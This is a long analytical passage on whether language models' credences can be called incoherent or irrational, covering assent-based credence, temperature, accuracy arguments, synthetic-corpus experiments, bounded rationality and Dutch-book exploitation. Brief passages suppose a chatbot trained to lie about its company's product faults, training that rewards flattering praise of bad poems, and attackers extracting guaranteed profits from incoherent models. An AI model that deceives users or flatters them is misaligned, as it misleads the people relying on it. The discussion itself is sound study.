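Probabilistic coherence is harder to apply to a language model, because the model assigns probabilities to tokens. A probability of 0.3 for "Paris" as the next word after "I love", for example, isn't a degree of belief in anything.

Hofweber and colleagues get from tokens to claims by considering how a model would reply to the question "Is it the case that p?". The simplest measure would be the probability of "yes". This is too low if the model might also agree by replying "sure" or "indeed", so they add up the probabilities of all such replies to get the assent probability, as(p). The total is still too low if the model often dodges the question, for example by replying that an AI can't discuss such matters. They therefore also add up the probabilities of "no", "never" and other ways of disagreeing, to get the dissent probability, ds(p), and leave everything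 else out:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether a certain bridge opened before 1900. It says yes with probability 0.54, says no with probability 0.06, and otherwise evades the question. Its credence is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.9. When we ask whether it is true that the bridge did not open before 1900, it says yes with probability 0.18 and no with probability 0.42, which gives a credence of 0.3. The two credences sum to 1.2, so they are incoherent.

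A rational believer would be as likely to agree with the negation of a claim as to disagree with the claim, but here the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.06. The definition deliberately allows this mismatch. If Hofweber and colleagues had defined the two probabilities as equal, every model would pass the negation check automatically. They also exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that p" from the definition, so that researchers can check whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credences.

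Keeling and Street (2024, *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*) doubt that anyone can read credences off a model's outputs so easily. One worry is temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities. If the only replies are "yes" and "no", this raises the odds of "yes" to the power 1/T. A credence of 0.9 at a temperature of 1 means odds of 9 to 1. At a temperature of 2 the odds fall to 3 to 1 and the credence to 0.75, and at a temperature of 0.5 the odds rise to 81 to 1 and the credence to about 0.99.

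The temperature setting can even make coherent credences incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a model gives them credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.50, 0.40 and 0.33, which sum to 1.23. If the model has credences, they should be in its weights and shouldn't depend on a setting the user picks. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the least arbitrary choice. An evaluator who adopts it can at least compare models on the same basis.

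### Joyce's accuracy argument

Hofweber and colleagues argue from accuracy alone that a model's credences in a claim and its negation should sum to 1. Unlike the Dutch book argument, theirs doesn't depend on bets, which a model may never make. It uses a result, published by the philosopher James Joyce in 1998, that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. If accuracy is measured by the Brier score, no other set is more accurate than a coherent one in every case.

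The forecasts of 0.6 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation were one such case, because 0.5 and 0.5 scored better whichever was true. In the bridge example, credences of 0.9 and 0.3 have a combined Brier score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 if the bridge did open before 1900, and 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 if it didn't. If the model lowered each credence by 0.1, its score would be 0.08 or 1.28, which is better by 0.02 in either case and requires no new information about the bridge.

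A model's credences in a claim and its negation can be plotted as a point in a square, with one credence along each side. The coherent pairs lie on the diagonal between (1, 0), which represents the claim being true, and (0, 1), which represents it being false. The combined Brier score is the squared distance from the model's point to the corner that matches the truth. If the point is off the diagonal, the nearest point on the diagonal is closer to both corners, by Pythagoras's theorem, so that coherent pair gets a better score whether the claim is true or false. If the point is already on the diagonal, no other point is closer to both corners. The same reasoning applies to more claims, in more dimensions.

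Joyce's result doesn't imply that every coherent set of credences is more accurate than every incoherent one, since a coherent set can still be far from the truth. It also doesn't establish whether becoming more coherent, without becoming fully coherent, improves accuracy.

The result also gives a reason to be coherent only where accuracy is the goal. Pre-training penalizes a model according to the probability it gives the next token, so a pre-trained model may gain nothing, by the standard it was trained on, from making its credences sum to 1. Hofweber and colleagues therefore need the earlier steps about the aim of truth, but an evaluator who simply wants accurate probabilities can use the result without them.

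Hofweber and colleagues want the stronger claim because people predict and explain each other's behaviour by assuming that they are roughly rational, and the same method might work on models. How much the claim adds depends partly on an unresolved dispute about people. Some philosophers hold that coherence is a requirement in its own right, while others hold that an incoherent person is at fault only because she must believe something against her evidence or reasons. If the second view is right, a model's incoherence is just a symptom of some other fault, and the evaluator already treats it as a symptom.

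### Failing to be rational or succeeding at learning the data

Hofweber and colleagues think that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness is still subject to a second standard, fidelity to its training text, and that the two standards conflict. When the model contradicts itself, it may have failed to be rational or it may have succeeded in learning inconsistent text, and its answers alone don't show which. Hofweber and colleagues suggest training models from scratch on artificial text with a controlled amount of inconsistency. If a model contradicted itself after training on perfectly consistent text, the text couldn't be the cause.

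Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, built a corpus of this kind. They took 100,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into ten short formulaic sentences, such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". At least six of the ten gave the right answer, and the rest could give a wrong one. Other sentences marked such claims as true or false, or combined them with "and", "or" and "not". In this partly invented world, some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's place of study affected their probable occupation.

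Hase and colleagues trained a model with 83 million weights on this corpus. They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences to compute the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach from that evidence. The language model learned more than 90% of the facts, but its probabilities differed from the Bayesian model's by 0.23 to 0.24 on average. They call this measure probabilistic coherence, although agreeing with an ideal reasoner requires more than obeying the probability axioms.

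They tested coherence in the narrower sense by comparing the probabilities the model gave to "true" after a claim and after its negation. These should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.22 on average. Checks on claims joined by "and" and "or" gave average errors of 0.34 and 0.21, but these are harder to interpret because the formulas treated the joined claims as independent, which the axioms of probability don't require.

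Hase and colleagues then edited single facts by training the language model briefly on a new answer. It learned each new answer but didn't adjust its other answers. In some cases the edit should have changed the answer to a related question, as when a new place of study made a different occupation more likely. The language model agreed with the Bayesian model on 97% of these related questions before the edit and 1% after. Its average error on the negation check barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.23.

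The experiment doesn't support Hofweber and colleagues' more favourable summary of it. They write that the model's probabilities appear to track the degree of incoherence in the training text, and they think this largely suggests that the norms have some effect on models. But Hase and colleagues used only one corpus, so they couldn't compare more and less coherent training text. They also never fine-tuned the model for truthfulness, and the corpus contained deliberate errors. By Hofweber and colleagues' own argument, this model was arational, so its incoherence can't count as irrationality.

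The corpus is also a problem, because its plain sentences and those marked true or false contained errors, while Hase and colleagues labelled every sentence with "not" correctly. Suppose seven of the ten marked sentences label it true that Arthur Green is an architect, and the other three label it false. The sentences that deny he is an architect are all labelled false. A model that copied these frequencies perfectly would give "true" a probability of 0.7 after the claim and 0 after its negation. These probabilities sum to 0.7, which is 0.3 short of the 1 that coherence requires. The average error of 0.22 could therefore mean that the model had learned its data well. Hase and colleagues instead suggest that the model hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and they note that a larger model might do better. Researchers would need to compare models trained on several corpora with the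 same facts but different amounts of contradiction to separate the two explanations. They would then have to fine-tune each model for truthfulness to test for irrationality.

A rise in coherence after fine-tuning wouldn't prove that a model had acquired the aim of truth. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained models on artificial text about a few objects arranged in an order. They then trained the models further on texts the models had generated, which added no new information about what was true, and the models' degrees of belief gradually became coherent.

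### Whether training aims at truth

Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the old philosophical worry that perception shows us only how the world appears. The comparison works when raters make honest mistakes. A model whose raters share a misconception can still have states that ought to be true, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees too high still has the function of showing the temperature.

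The argument that training gives a model the aim of truth is weaker when raters reward what they like. If someone shows a chatbot a bad poem, and raters prefer the reply that praises it, the training has rewarded the model for pleasing people. Most feedback probably rewards both accuracy and pleasing replies, so a model could have the aim of truth in chemistry but not in literary criticism. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems makes a stronger case because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but only for subjects in which a program can check the answers.

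*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested models from the Mistral family on the accuracy and logical consistency of their answers to multiple-choice questions. The versions fine-tuned to follow instructions did about as well on both as the pre-trained ones. One might expect a difference if fine-tuning gave a model's states a new aim. But the result doesn't refute Hofweber and colleagues, since a norm can apply to a model that gets no closer to meeting it, and training a model to follow instructions is different from training it to be truthful. It does suggest that evaluators can't tell from a model's answers whether the norms apply to it. They have to look at how and why the developers trained it.

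A more basic objection is that aiming at truth isn't enough to bring something under rationality norms. The publisher of a railway timetable means every entry to be true, yet nobody calls the timetable irrational when two of its pages conflict. Hase and colleagues consider the related possibility that language models are like databases, in which case any inconsistency would be the fault of the people who built them. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this conclusion by assuming that a model, unlike a timetable, has internal states that represent the world and cause its answers.

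Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They cite experiments in which researchers trained a second neural network on a language model's internal activity as it processed sentences. The second network could predict better than chance whether a sentence was true. But a state can carry information about truth without being a belief. If a model had desires that happened to match the facts, the second network would succeed just as well. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees, as credences do.

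*The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) takes a more pragmatic approach, drawn from social scientists who had to decide whether to call strange behaviour in other cultures irrational. It proposes that different explanations suit different cases, and that some of a model's odd behaviour is better explained in non-rational terms. GPT-3.5-turbo's conflicting forecasts are a plausible example, since the model's tendency to overlook the word "not" explains them better than a pair of conflicting beliefs would.

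### What a model says and what it believes

The definition of credence covers only what a model would say when asked. Hofweber and colleagues call this revealed belief, and accept that their method wouldn't work on a model that had learned to lie. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to deny that the company's product has faults, even though the chatbot's internal states register them accurately. Under the definition, the chatbot has a low credence that the product is faulty. If it denies every fault consistently, it will also pass the consistency tests.

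Researchers could instead look for beliefs inside the model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether an internal structure represents what a model believes. The structure should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should use it. Coherence alone isn't enough, because many structures inside a model are likely to be approximately coherent.

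This approach makes it harder to find out whether a model is rational. If researchers accept a structure as a belief only when it is coherent, they can't discover that the model's beliefs are incoherent. The standards allow for degrees, so a somewhat incoherent structure could still qualify as a belief because of its accuracy and use. But the more weight researchers give to coherence when they identify beliefs, the less they learn by then testing those beliefs for coherence. The definition based on assent and dissent avoids this problem, but it treats whatever the model assents to as something it believes.

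### Whose beliefs the answers express

Conflicting beliefs are a fault only if they belong to the same believer. If two sisters disagree about when a bridge opened, neither need be irrational. The account of chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes it unclear whether a chatbot is a single believer. The paper compares a chatbot to an improvising actor who draws on all the people and characters in the training text and hasn't settled on one character in advance. At each point in a conversation, many different characters could have said what the chatbot has said so far, and its next words rule some of them out.

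They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, and finally gives up. The chatbot then names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A person who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. The chatbot gave consistent answers without ever settling on an object.

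The same idea can explain incoherence. Suppose a model answers either as an enthusiast, who is certain that a herbal remedy works, or as a sceptic, who is certain that it doesn't. It answers as the enthusiast with probability 0.6 when asked "Does it work?" and as the sceptic with probability 0.6 when asked "Is it the case that it doesn't work?" The model then has a credence of 0.6 in both the claim and its negation, although each character is coherent. If the mixture of characters had been the same for both questions, the credences would have summed to 1, because an average of coherent credences is coherent. So a sum of 1.2 means either that at least one character is incoherent or that the wording changed the mixture.

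An evaluator can respond by instructing the model to answer every question as a knowledgeable and honest assistant, much as Andrews recommends, and comparing only the answers it gives in that role. Shanahan and colleagues accept that a suitable prompt can call up such a character. They also limit their account to pre-trained models, and say that after fine-tuning the distinction between the model and the characters it plays may start to break down. Hase and colleagues think fine-tuning on human feedback may give a model beliefs of its own, but they think nobody knows how far this has happened.

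The evaluator can also generate each answer several times to check whether the role comes with a settled view. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the answers will vary widely if the chatbot is making things up, and very little if it has false information in its weights and is playing a character who tells the truth. In their example, a chatbot whose training text ends before the 2022 World Cup final will keep naming France as the world champions, as a well-informed person would have in 2018.

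On this response, the test measures only the assistant's coherence, and the same model might contradict itself when it plays a salesman or a novelist. The response also changes where the aim of truth comes from. Hofweber and colleagues located that aim in training, which let them separate models under the norms from arational ones. But if a prompt can produce a character who tries to tell the truth, it can do so in a model that has only been pre-trained. Either the norms apply to that character, and the distinction between the two kinds of model disappears, or they don't, and a fixed role isn't enough to create a believer. Someone who only wants to know whether she can depend on the assistant doesn't need to settle this question, because she will be using the assistant's answers.

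## The case that ideal coherence is the wrong standard for limited systems

Sceptics argue that coherence is the wrong standard for any reasoner with limited time and computation. They don't defend contradictions as such, but they argue that finding and removing them takes effort that a limited reasoner could often spend better, so a standard that ignores the effort will count sensible reasoners as failures. Their best-known texts are about people, but computers have limits too. Theirargument therefore challenges both evaluators who check a model's answers against each other and philosophers who call the model irrational, since both assume that it should be coherent.

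### The cost of checking many beliefs

Suppose someone's beliefs are built from 100 simple claims, joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if", and each claim could be true or false regardless of the others. The most straightforward way to check the beliefs for consistency is to make a truth table, which has one row for each combination of true and false claims, and look for a row in which every belief is true. Each extra claim doubles the number of rows, so 100 claims need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

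In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it ran for twenty billion years, it could not finish checking whether a set of beliefs with only 138 independent claims is consistent. Checking the beliefs two at a time takes far less computation, since 100 beliefs form only 4,950 pairs, but it misses conflicts that appear only when three or more beliefs are combined.

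There are better methods than truth tables for finding a row that makes every statement true, but no known method always finds one quickly when the set of statements is large. This problem is called satisfiability, and in 1971 Stephen Cook proved that it is what computer scientists now call NP-complete. Checking a proposed row is quick, but a method that always found one quickly would also give fast solutions to many other problems that have no known fast solution, such as the hardest scheduling problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

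The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't prove that any particular body of beliefs is too hard to check. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check circuit designs with hundreds of thousands of variables, and these programs often finish quickly because real designs have a structure they can exploit. To check a chatbot this way, though, someone would first have to translate its answers into logical formulas, and people could ask it an unlimited number of questions.

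Cherniak concluded that rationality requires much less than consistency. A person must sometimes eliminate some of the inconsistencies in her beliefs, or we would have no reason to credit her with beliefs at all, but she needn't eliminate all of them. She can also miss an easy inference if she doesn't recall the relevant facts at the right moment. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man who knows that a flame can ignite petrol holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty.

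Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic is about which claims follow from which, while reasoning is about what to believe next. Every belief has endless trivial consequences (if Paris is in France, then Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese), and anyone who tried to believe them all would fill her mind with clutter. Harman also thought that someone who discovers an inconsistency in her beliefs, but lacks the time or ability to find its source, can reasonably keep the conflicting beliefs for now and avoid drawing conclusions from the conflict. For example, a traveller whose notes place her hotel on both banks of the river can still use them to check her train time.

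These arguments work for failures over thousands of claims, but they are much less convincing for a claim and its negation, where the truth table has only two rows. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with its reasoning set to low. The model gave a 50% chance to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance to a candidate who is not a Democrat winning. It gave a 35% chance to a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance to neither happening.

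A forecaster doesn't need to compare two answers to make them coherent if she reaches both by the same sound method. This weakens a sceptic's objection that the model never had both answers in view because the questions came in separate chats. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested models on a task where such a method was available. They divided a stock's possible daily returns into four bands, which can be combined into 14 events. They then showed 15 models the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range, using a new session for every question. A forecaster who counted how many of the 60 returns fell in the range and divided by 60 would be perfectly coherent across all 14 questions, even if she didn't remember her earlier answers.

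The models' forecasts were not coherent. Across 100 cases, the average sure loss per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So in a typical case, making the Mistral model's 14 forecasts coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar gave it the number of past returns in each band, but much less coherent when they told it to count the returns itself, start from the resulting proportions and then apply judgment. Details with no bearing on returns could raise incoherence tenfold. There were only four possible outcomes, so the computational difficulty of checking a large body of beliefs can't explain any of this. A sceptic can still say that an error of 0.002, a fifth of a percentage point, isn't worth removing.

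### The preface paradox

In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described a case in which inconsistent beliefs seem reasonable. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each of them. She knows that careful authors make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book surely contains some errors. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is correct, the preface is wrong.

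Suppose a writer's book makes 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are independent. She should expect three errors, and the chance that there are none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She could make her beliefs consistent by claiming in the preface that the book is free of errors, but that claim would probably be false. Counting the preface, she would then expect 3.95 false statements, compared with 3.05 if the preface said the book contained at least one error. Or she could cut the book until it was more likely than not to be free of errors, but that would leave at most 68 claims, and about 230 of the 232 she deleted would have been true.

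The preface paradox is a problem for the norm of logical consistency, because that norm treats belief as all or nothing, but it isn't a problem for probabilistic coherence. An author can have a credence of 0.99 in each claim in a book and 0.05 in all of them together without violating the probability axioms. So the paradox is not a reason to excuse a model that gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.6.

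The evaluator can also still infer that there is an error, but the inference establishes much less than it does for a pair of answers. When a model says yes to both a claim and its negation, at least one of the two answers is wrong, an error rate of at least half. When the author's 301 statements conflict, at least one is wrong, but that is only a third of one percent and no more than she admitted in her preface. A chatbot that answers 300 questions and adds that some of its answers are probably mistaken is in the same position, and its developers should not remove the warning just to make it consistent.

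### What incoherence costs people

Philosophers usually defend coherence norms by arguing that anyone who violates them will make choices with some undesirable feature. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) describes this pattern of argument for norms on beliefs or preferences. The Dutch book argument applies it to credences.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig examined whether incoherent people really do worse. On their ecological view, a way of deciding is good if it works in the environment where people use it, and coherence is valuable only for the benefits it brings. They searched the research literature for evidence that well-known violations of coherence, including intransitive preferences and framing effects, had left people measurably worse off, and found little.

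Many experiments on incoherence record the violation without measuring its consequences, so the lack of evidence that incoherence does harm does not show that it is harmless. Two studies that did look for consequences found different patterns. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer surveyed economists about a screening test for prostate cancer and found that those whose beliefs agreed with Bayes' rule were less accurate about the risks than average. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave members of Dutch households a series of budgeting choices and found that choices one standard deviation more consistent were associated with 15–19% more household wealth. Neither study shows that consistency caused the difference.

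### Exploiting a language model

People with inconsistent preferences or beliefs may avoid losses because they rarely meet anyone trying to exploit them, and because they notice when they keep losing. Language models may be more vulnerable because the same weights serve every user, an attacker can easily try thousands of questions, and a model that loses money in one chat has no record of it in the next. Andrews recommends tests of the axioms partly because evaluators can easily generate large numbers of synthetic choice problems for language models, but attackers can generate them just as easily.

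*From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass, a region of Ukraine, at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. If the model traded at those prices, an attacker could buy a ticket from it for 60 cents that pays $1 if the first event happens, and sell it a similar ticket on the second event for 80 cents. Whenever the second ticket pays, so does the first, so the attacker keeps at least 20 cents. The same model put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027 at 3%, but at 10% when the question was worded as a death toll in four figures. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had already reported that ChatGPT was open to Dutch books because it failed to recognise equivalent statements.

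Incoherent preferences allow a similar trick, called the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) illustrates it with someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She starts with A, trades it for C, and then trades C for B. Because she prefers A to B, she pays a small fee to swap B for A. She ends up with A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the process.

One objection is that she could see this coming and refuse the first trade. Another is that she could make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this version of the argument, but he describes other versions that work against people with foresight, and argues that sticking to a plan has its own problems. (The essay *there are no coherence theorems* disputes the broader claim that theorems show any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility must follow a strategy inferior to another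 available one.) A model that receives each offer in a new session has neither defence, because it has no record of the last trade or of any plan it made. Its developers could give it a log of past trades.

It is less clear how often language models have such preferences. Simon Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that anything that works by predicting the next word is bound to have incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences. He suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI. But *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on choices designed to reveal intransitivity in people, and the models generally satisfied the axiom. The only violations came from versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions. Goldstein's argument is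 compatible with this result, because incoherence that is certain to exist can still be small or rare. But the result does suggest that an attacker might have to search for a while to find intransitive preferences to exploit.

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) regard both weaknesses as a growing safety concern now that language models act for people in tasks such as automated negotiation. They rely on earlier research for evidence that models commonly violate the norms, and propose adding a "rationality layer" between the model and the outside world. The layer samples the model's answers repeatedly and treats the samples like the opinions of a group that has to reach a joint decision. It combines the sampled beliefs into one coherent set of probabilities. For preferences, it records which option wins the majority in each pair, then applies a voting rule that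 repeatedly divides the options into groups until no cycle is left.

Methods for aggregating votes suit this problem because majority voting can produce a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. If sampling produces several different rankings that are each consistent, the model's majority preferences may be cyclic for the same reason. The proposal also weakens the sceptics' argument that coherence takes too much computation. For a small group of related questions, a separate program can enforce coherence with some extra sampling, whether or not the model itself could. But the program can only reconcile answers that have been identified as related, and an attacker will try to hide the connection.

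A sceptic could propose an easier defence: trading only at a margin. In the election example, a model that buys tickets only at three cents below its own estimates pays 47 cents for one and 52 for the other, so it spends 99 cents and always gets a dollar back. The model is still as incoherent as before, but this Dutch book no longer works. In general, a margin as large as the sure loss per unit staked removes the guaranteed profit. With GPT-OSS-120B in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, the average guaranteed profit reached one cent per dollar in only six of 100 cases. The Mistral model would need a margin of about 20 cents, which would also rule out many good trades.

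Nobody could trade on the forecasts in that experiment, so no money changed hands. A chatbot that only gives its forecasts to a reader can't be bankrupted by them, though the reader may be misled. The ecological view is right that the danger from exploitation depends on whether the model has authority to spend money and on who deals with it, but this leads to different verdicts for a trading program and a shopper.

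### Satisficing, bounded optimality and resource rationality

The oldest alternative standard that sceptics have proposed is satisficing, Herbert Simon's 1950s term for choosing an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house can set a minimum price and accept the first offer that reaches it, instead of trying to work out the best time to sell. If offers are slow to arrive, she lowers the minimum. An evaluator applying this standard to a language model would measure how often its answers reach a level that the user has set for the task. If a programmer wants code that passes her tests within a minute, any program that does so counts as a success, even if the model would have written a different one yesterday.

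Stuart Russell defended a more demanding standard, bounded optimality, in *Rationality and Intelligence* (1997). He pointed out that a program can be designed to find the perfect move in chess and still be useless because it would need billions of years to do so. He therefore asked which program is best for a given machine. In symbols, with M for the machine, E for its environment and U for a utility function that scores how things turn out:

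l* = the program l, among those that M can run, with the highest expected value of U in E

This standard applies to the program as a whole rather than to its individual decisions. The best program for a slow machine may sometimes contradict itself if preventing contradictions would delay all its other answers. To test a language model this way, an evaluator would compare it with the best program that could run on the same hardware in the same time. Nobody knows what that program is, but the model falls short of the standard if another program gives better answers on the same hardware in the same time.

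Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths built on this idea to study the human mind in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They look for the mental strategy, among those a human brain can carry out, that best balances good results against the time and effort it takes. A bias can then be part of a good compromise between the two.

The same calculation applies to a forecasting model. Suppose its forecasts vary at random between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and it reports the average of n runs. The randomness then adds 0.01/n to its expected Brier score. Suppose also that the user considers each run's computation as bad as adding 0.0004 to that score. The total, 0.01/n + 0.0004n, is lowest at five runs, so by this standard the model should stop there. Yet even if its long-run averages are coherent, its five-run forecasts for a claim and its negation will add up to a number that differs from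 1 by about 0.05 on average.

If the model has both forecasts in its context, however, it can subtract half the excess from each. This takes almost no computation and, in the example, removes half of the penalty that the randomness added, as much as doubling the number of runs would. So under resource rationality, incoherence is excusable when the related answers are in different chats, or when there are thousands of them, but the model should fix it when doing so takes this little computation.

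An evaluator could use resource rationality to measure how much accuracy a model gains from extra computation, and whether it spends more on the questions where more thinking helps. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the expected-utility axioms, but substantially fewer when models used more text to reason before answering. The longer reasoning is better by the ideal standard, but by the resource-rational standard it is better only if the improvement is worth the time and electricity. This judgment is easy to abuse, because an evaluator can make almost any behaviour look sensible by deciding how heavily to count the resources used after seeing it. She has to fix those weights in advance or measure them independently.

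All three standards also depend on an account of what makes an answer good. Simon's seller needs a minimum price, Russell's formula takes U as given, and Lieder and Griffiths have to put a value on results before they can subtract any costs. Russell's standard also keeps the rule of maximizing expected utility, but applies it to the choice of a program instead of to each choice the program makes. The designer choosing the program still needs coherent probabilities.

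Accuracy is the obvious measure of a good answer to a factual question, but evaluators usually turn to consistency tests because they have no answer key. They can measure how much computation the model used, but not whether the answers justified that computation. A conflict between two answers still reveals an error, even if the model came from the best program its hardware could run.

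## Whether getting closer to an unreachable ideal is an improvement

No language model will have enough time and computation to make its credences fully coherent across everything people can ask it about. Defenders of coherence can accept this and still say that a model should come as close as it can. But partial progress towards some ideals makes things worse, even though fully meeting them would be best. If coherence is like that, a consistency score can't show which of two imperfect models is better, because the one with the better score might be the worse forecaster.

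### The theory of the second best

A perfectly efficient economy meets a long list of conditions. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting another can lower people's welfare. A government that cannot meet them all should therefore not necessarily meet as many as possible. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, illustrates the idea with a cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate for a chocolate cake. She should buy a cake or choose another recipe rather than follow the rest of the original recipe exactly.

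Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, worked through an example with three goods that matter equally to consumers. The first has no tax, the second has a 10% tax that nobody can remove, and the government can change the tax on the third. In an ideal economy, no good would be taxed. Yet abolishing the tax on the third good lowers welfare if that tax is under 9.6%, and the best rate is 4.6%. A tax on the third good wastefully pushes people towards the first, but it also stops them from buying the third just to avoid the tax on the second.

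The theorem is about mathematical optimization in general. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, suggests that it could apply to rules for imperfect reasoners and to the performance of algorithms. But according to Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, it applies only if the goal and its constraint depend on at least three continuous quantities, and the best value of one quantity depends on the values of the others. A car and petrol are related in this way, since neither gets anyone to work without the other. *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* adds that the theorem concerns ratios between quantities, so it doesn't show much about whether people should generally try to get close to an ideal.

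"Close" is also ambiguous. In one of Daoust's examples, the ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, a host who still makes cake for 100 matches one more feature of the ideal party, but wastes the cake. Counting the consistency checks a model passes is a crude measure for the same reason. The forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, but that doesn't make her forecasts useful. Ranking imperfect models requires a better measure of closeness and a reason to think that being closer by that measure is an improvement.

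### Distance from the nearest coherent credences

The philosopher Julia Staffel has done the most to supply both. *Unsettled Thoughts* (Staffel 2018) argues that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel 2015) had already compared several measures of incoherence and favoured one based on Dutch book losses, together with a matching measure of the distance to the nearest coherent credences.

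In 2017 Glauber De Bona and Staffel used a measure of inaccuracy to define how far one set of credences is from another. With the Brier score, this distance is the sum of the squared differences between the credences. If a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, the closest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, so its incoherence is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

Let p be an incoherent set of credences and p\* the nearest coherent set. De Bona and Staffel considered every point on the straight line from p to p\*:

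p_λ = (1 − λ)p + λp\*, where λ is greater than 0 and at most 1

They proved that each of these points is less incoherent than p and more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. The measure of inaccuracy has to meet four conditions:

- It is additive, so the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each credence.
- It is continuous, so a tiny change in a credence can't cause a jump in the penalty.
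- It is strictly proper, which means that someone who thinks a claim has probability 0.7 expects a lower penalty from reporting 0.7 than from reporting any other number.
- It is convex, so the penalty for a mixture of two sets of credences is never higher than the same mixture of their penalties.

The Brier score meets all four. By an extension of Joyce's argument, the nearest coherent set p\* has a lower penalty than p whatever the truth is. Because the score is convex, the penalty at any point between p and p\* is at most a weighted average of the penalties at those two points, so a partial repair, which moves p part of the way to p\*, also lowers the penalty.

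A different repair may remove just as much incoherence but lack this guarantee. The table compares four ways to change the credences 0.6 and 0.6. The sure loss, L(p) in Andrews's linear program, is the most that a bettor can be certain of winning per unit staked.

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Brier score if the claim is true | Brier score if it is false | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
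| 0.6 and 0.6 (no repair) | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0 |

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both a claim and its negation. Moving both credences to 0.55 leaves the model incoherent but reduces its total squared error whether the claim is true or false. Moving to 0.4 in the claim and 0.6 in its negation makes the model coherent, but its error rises by 0.20 if the claim is true and falls by 0.20 if it is false. An engineer would make this second change if she trusted the model's credence in the negation and subtracted it from 1 to get the credence in the claim. She would in effect be betting that the claim is false. That is a good bet if the evidence gives the claim a probability below 0.5, but the incoherence itself provides no such evidence. The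 only coherent pairs certain to reduce the error are those with a credence in the claim between about 0.490 and 0.510.

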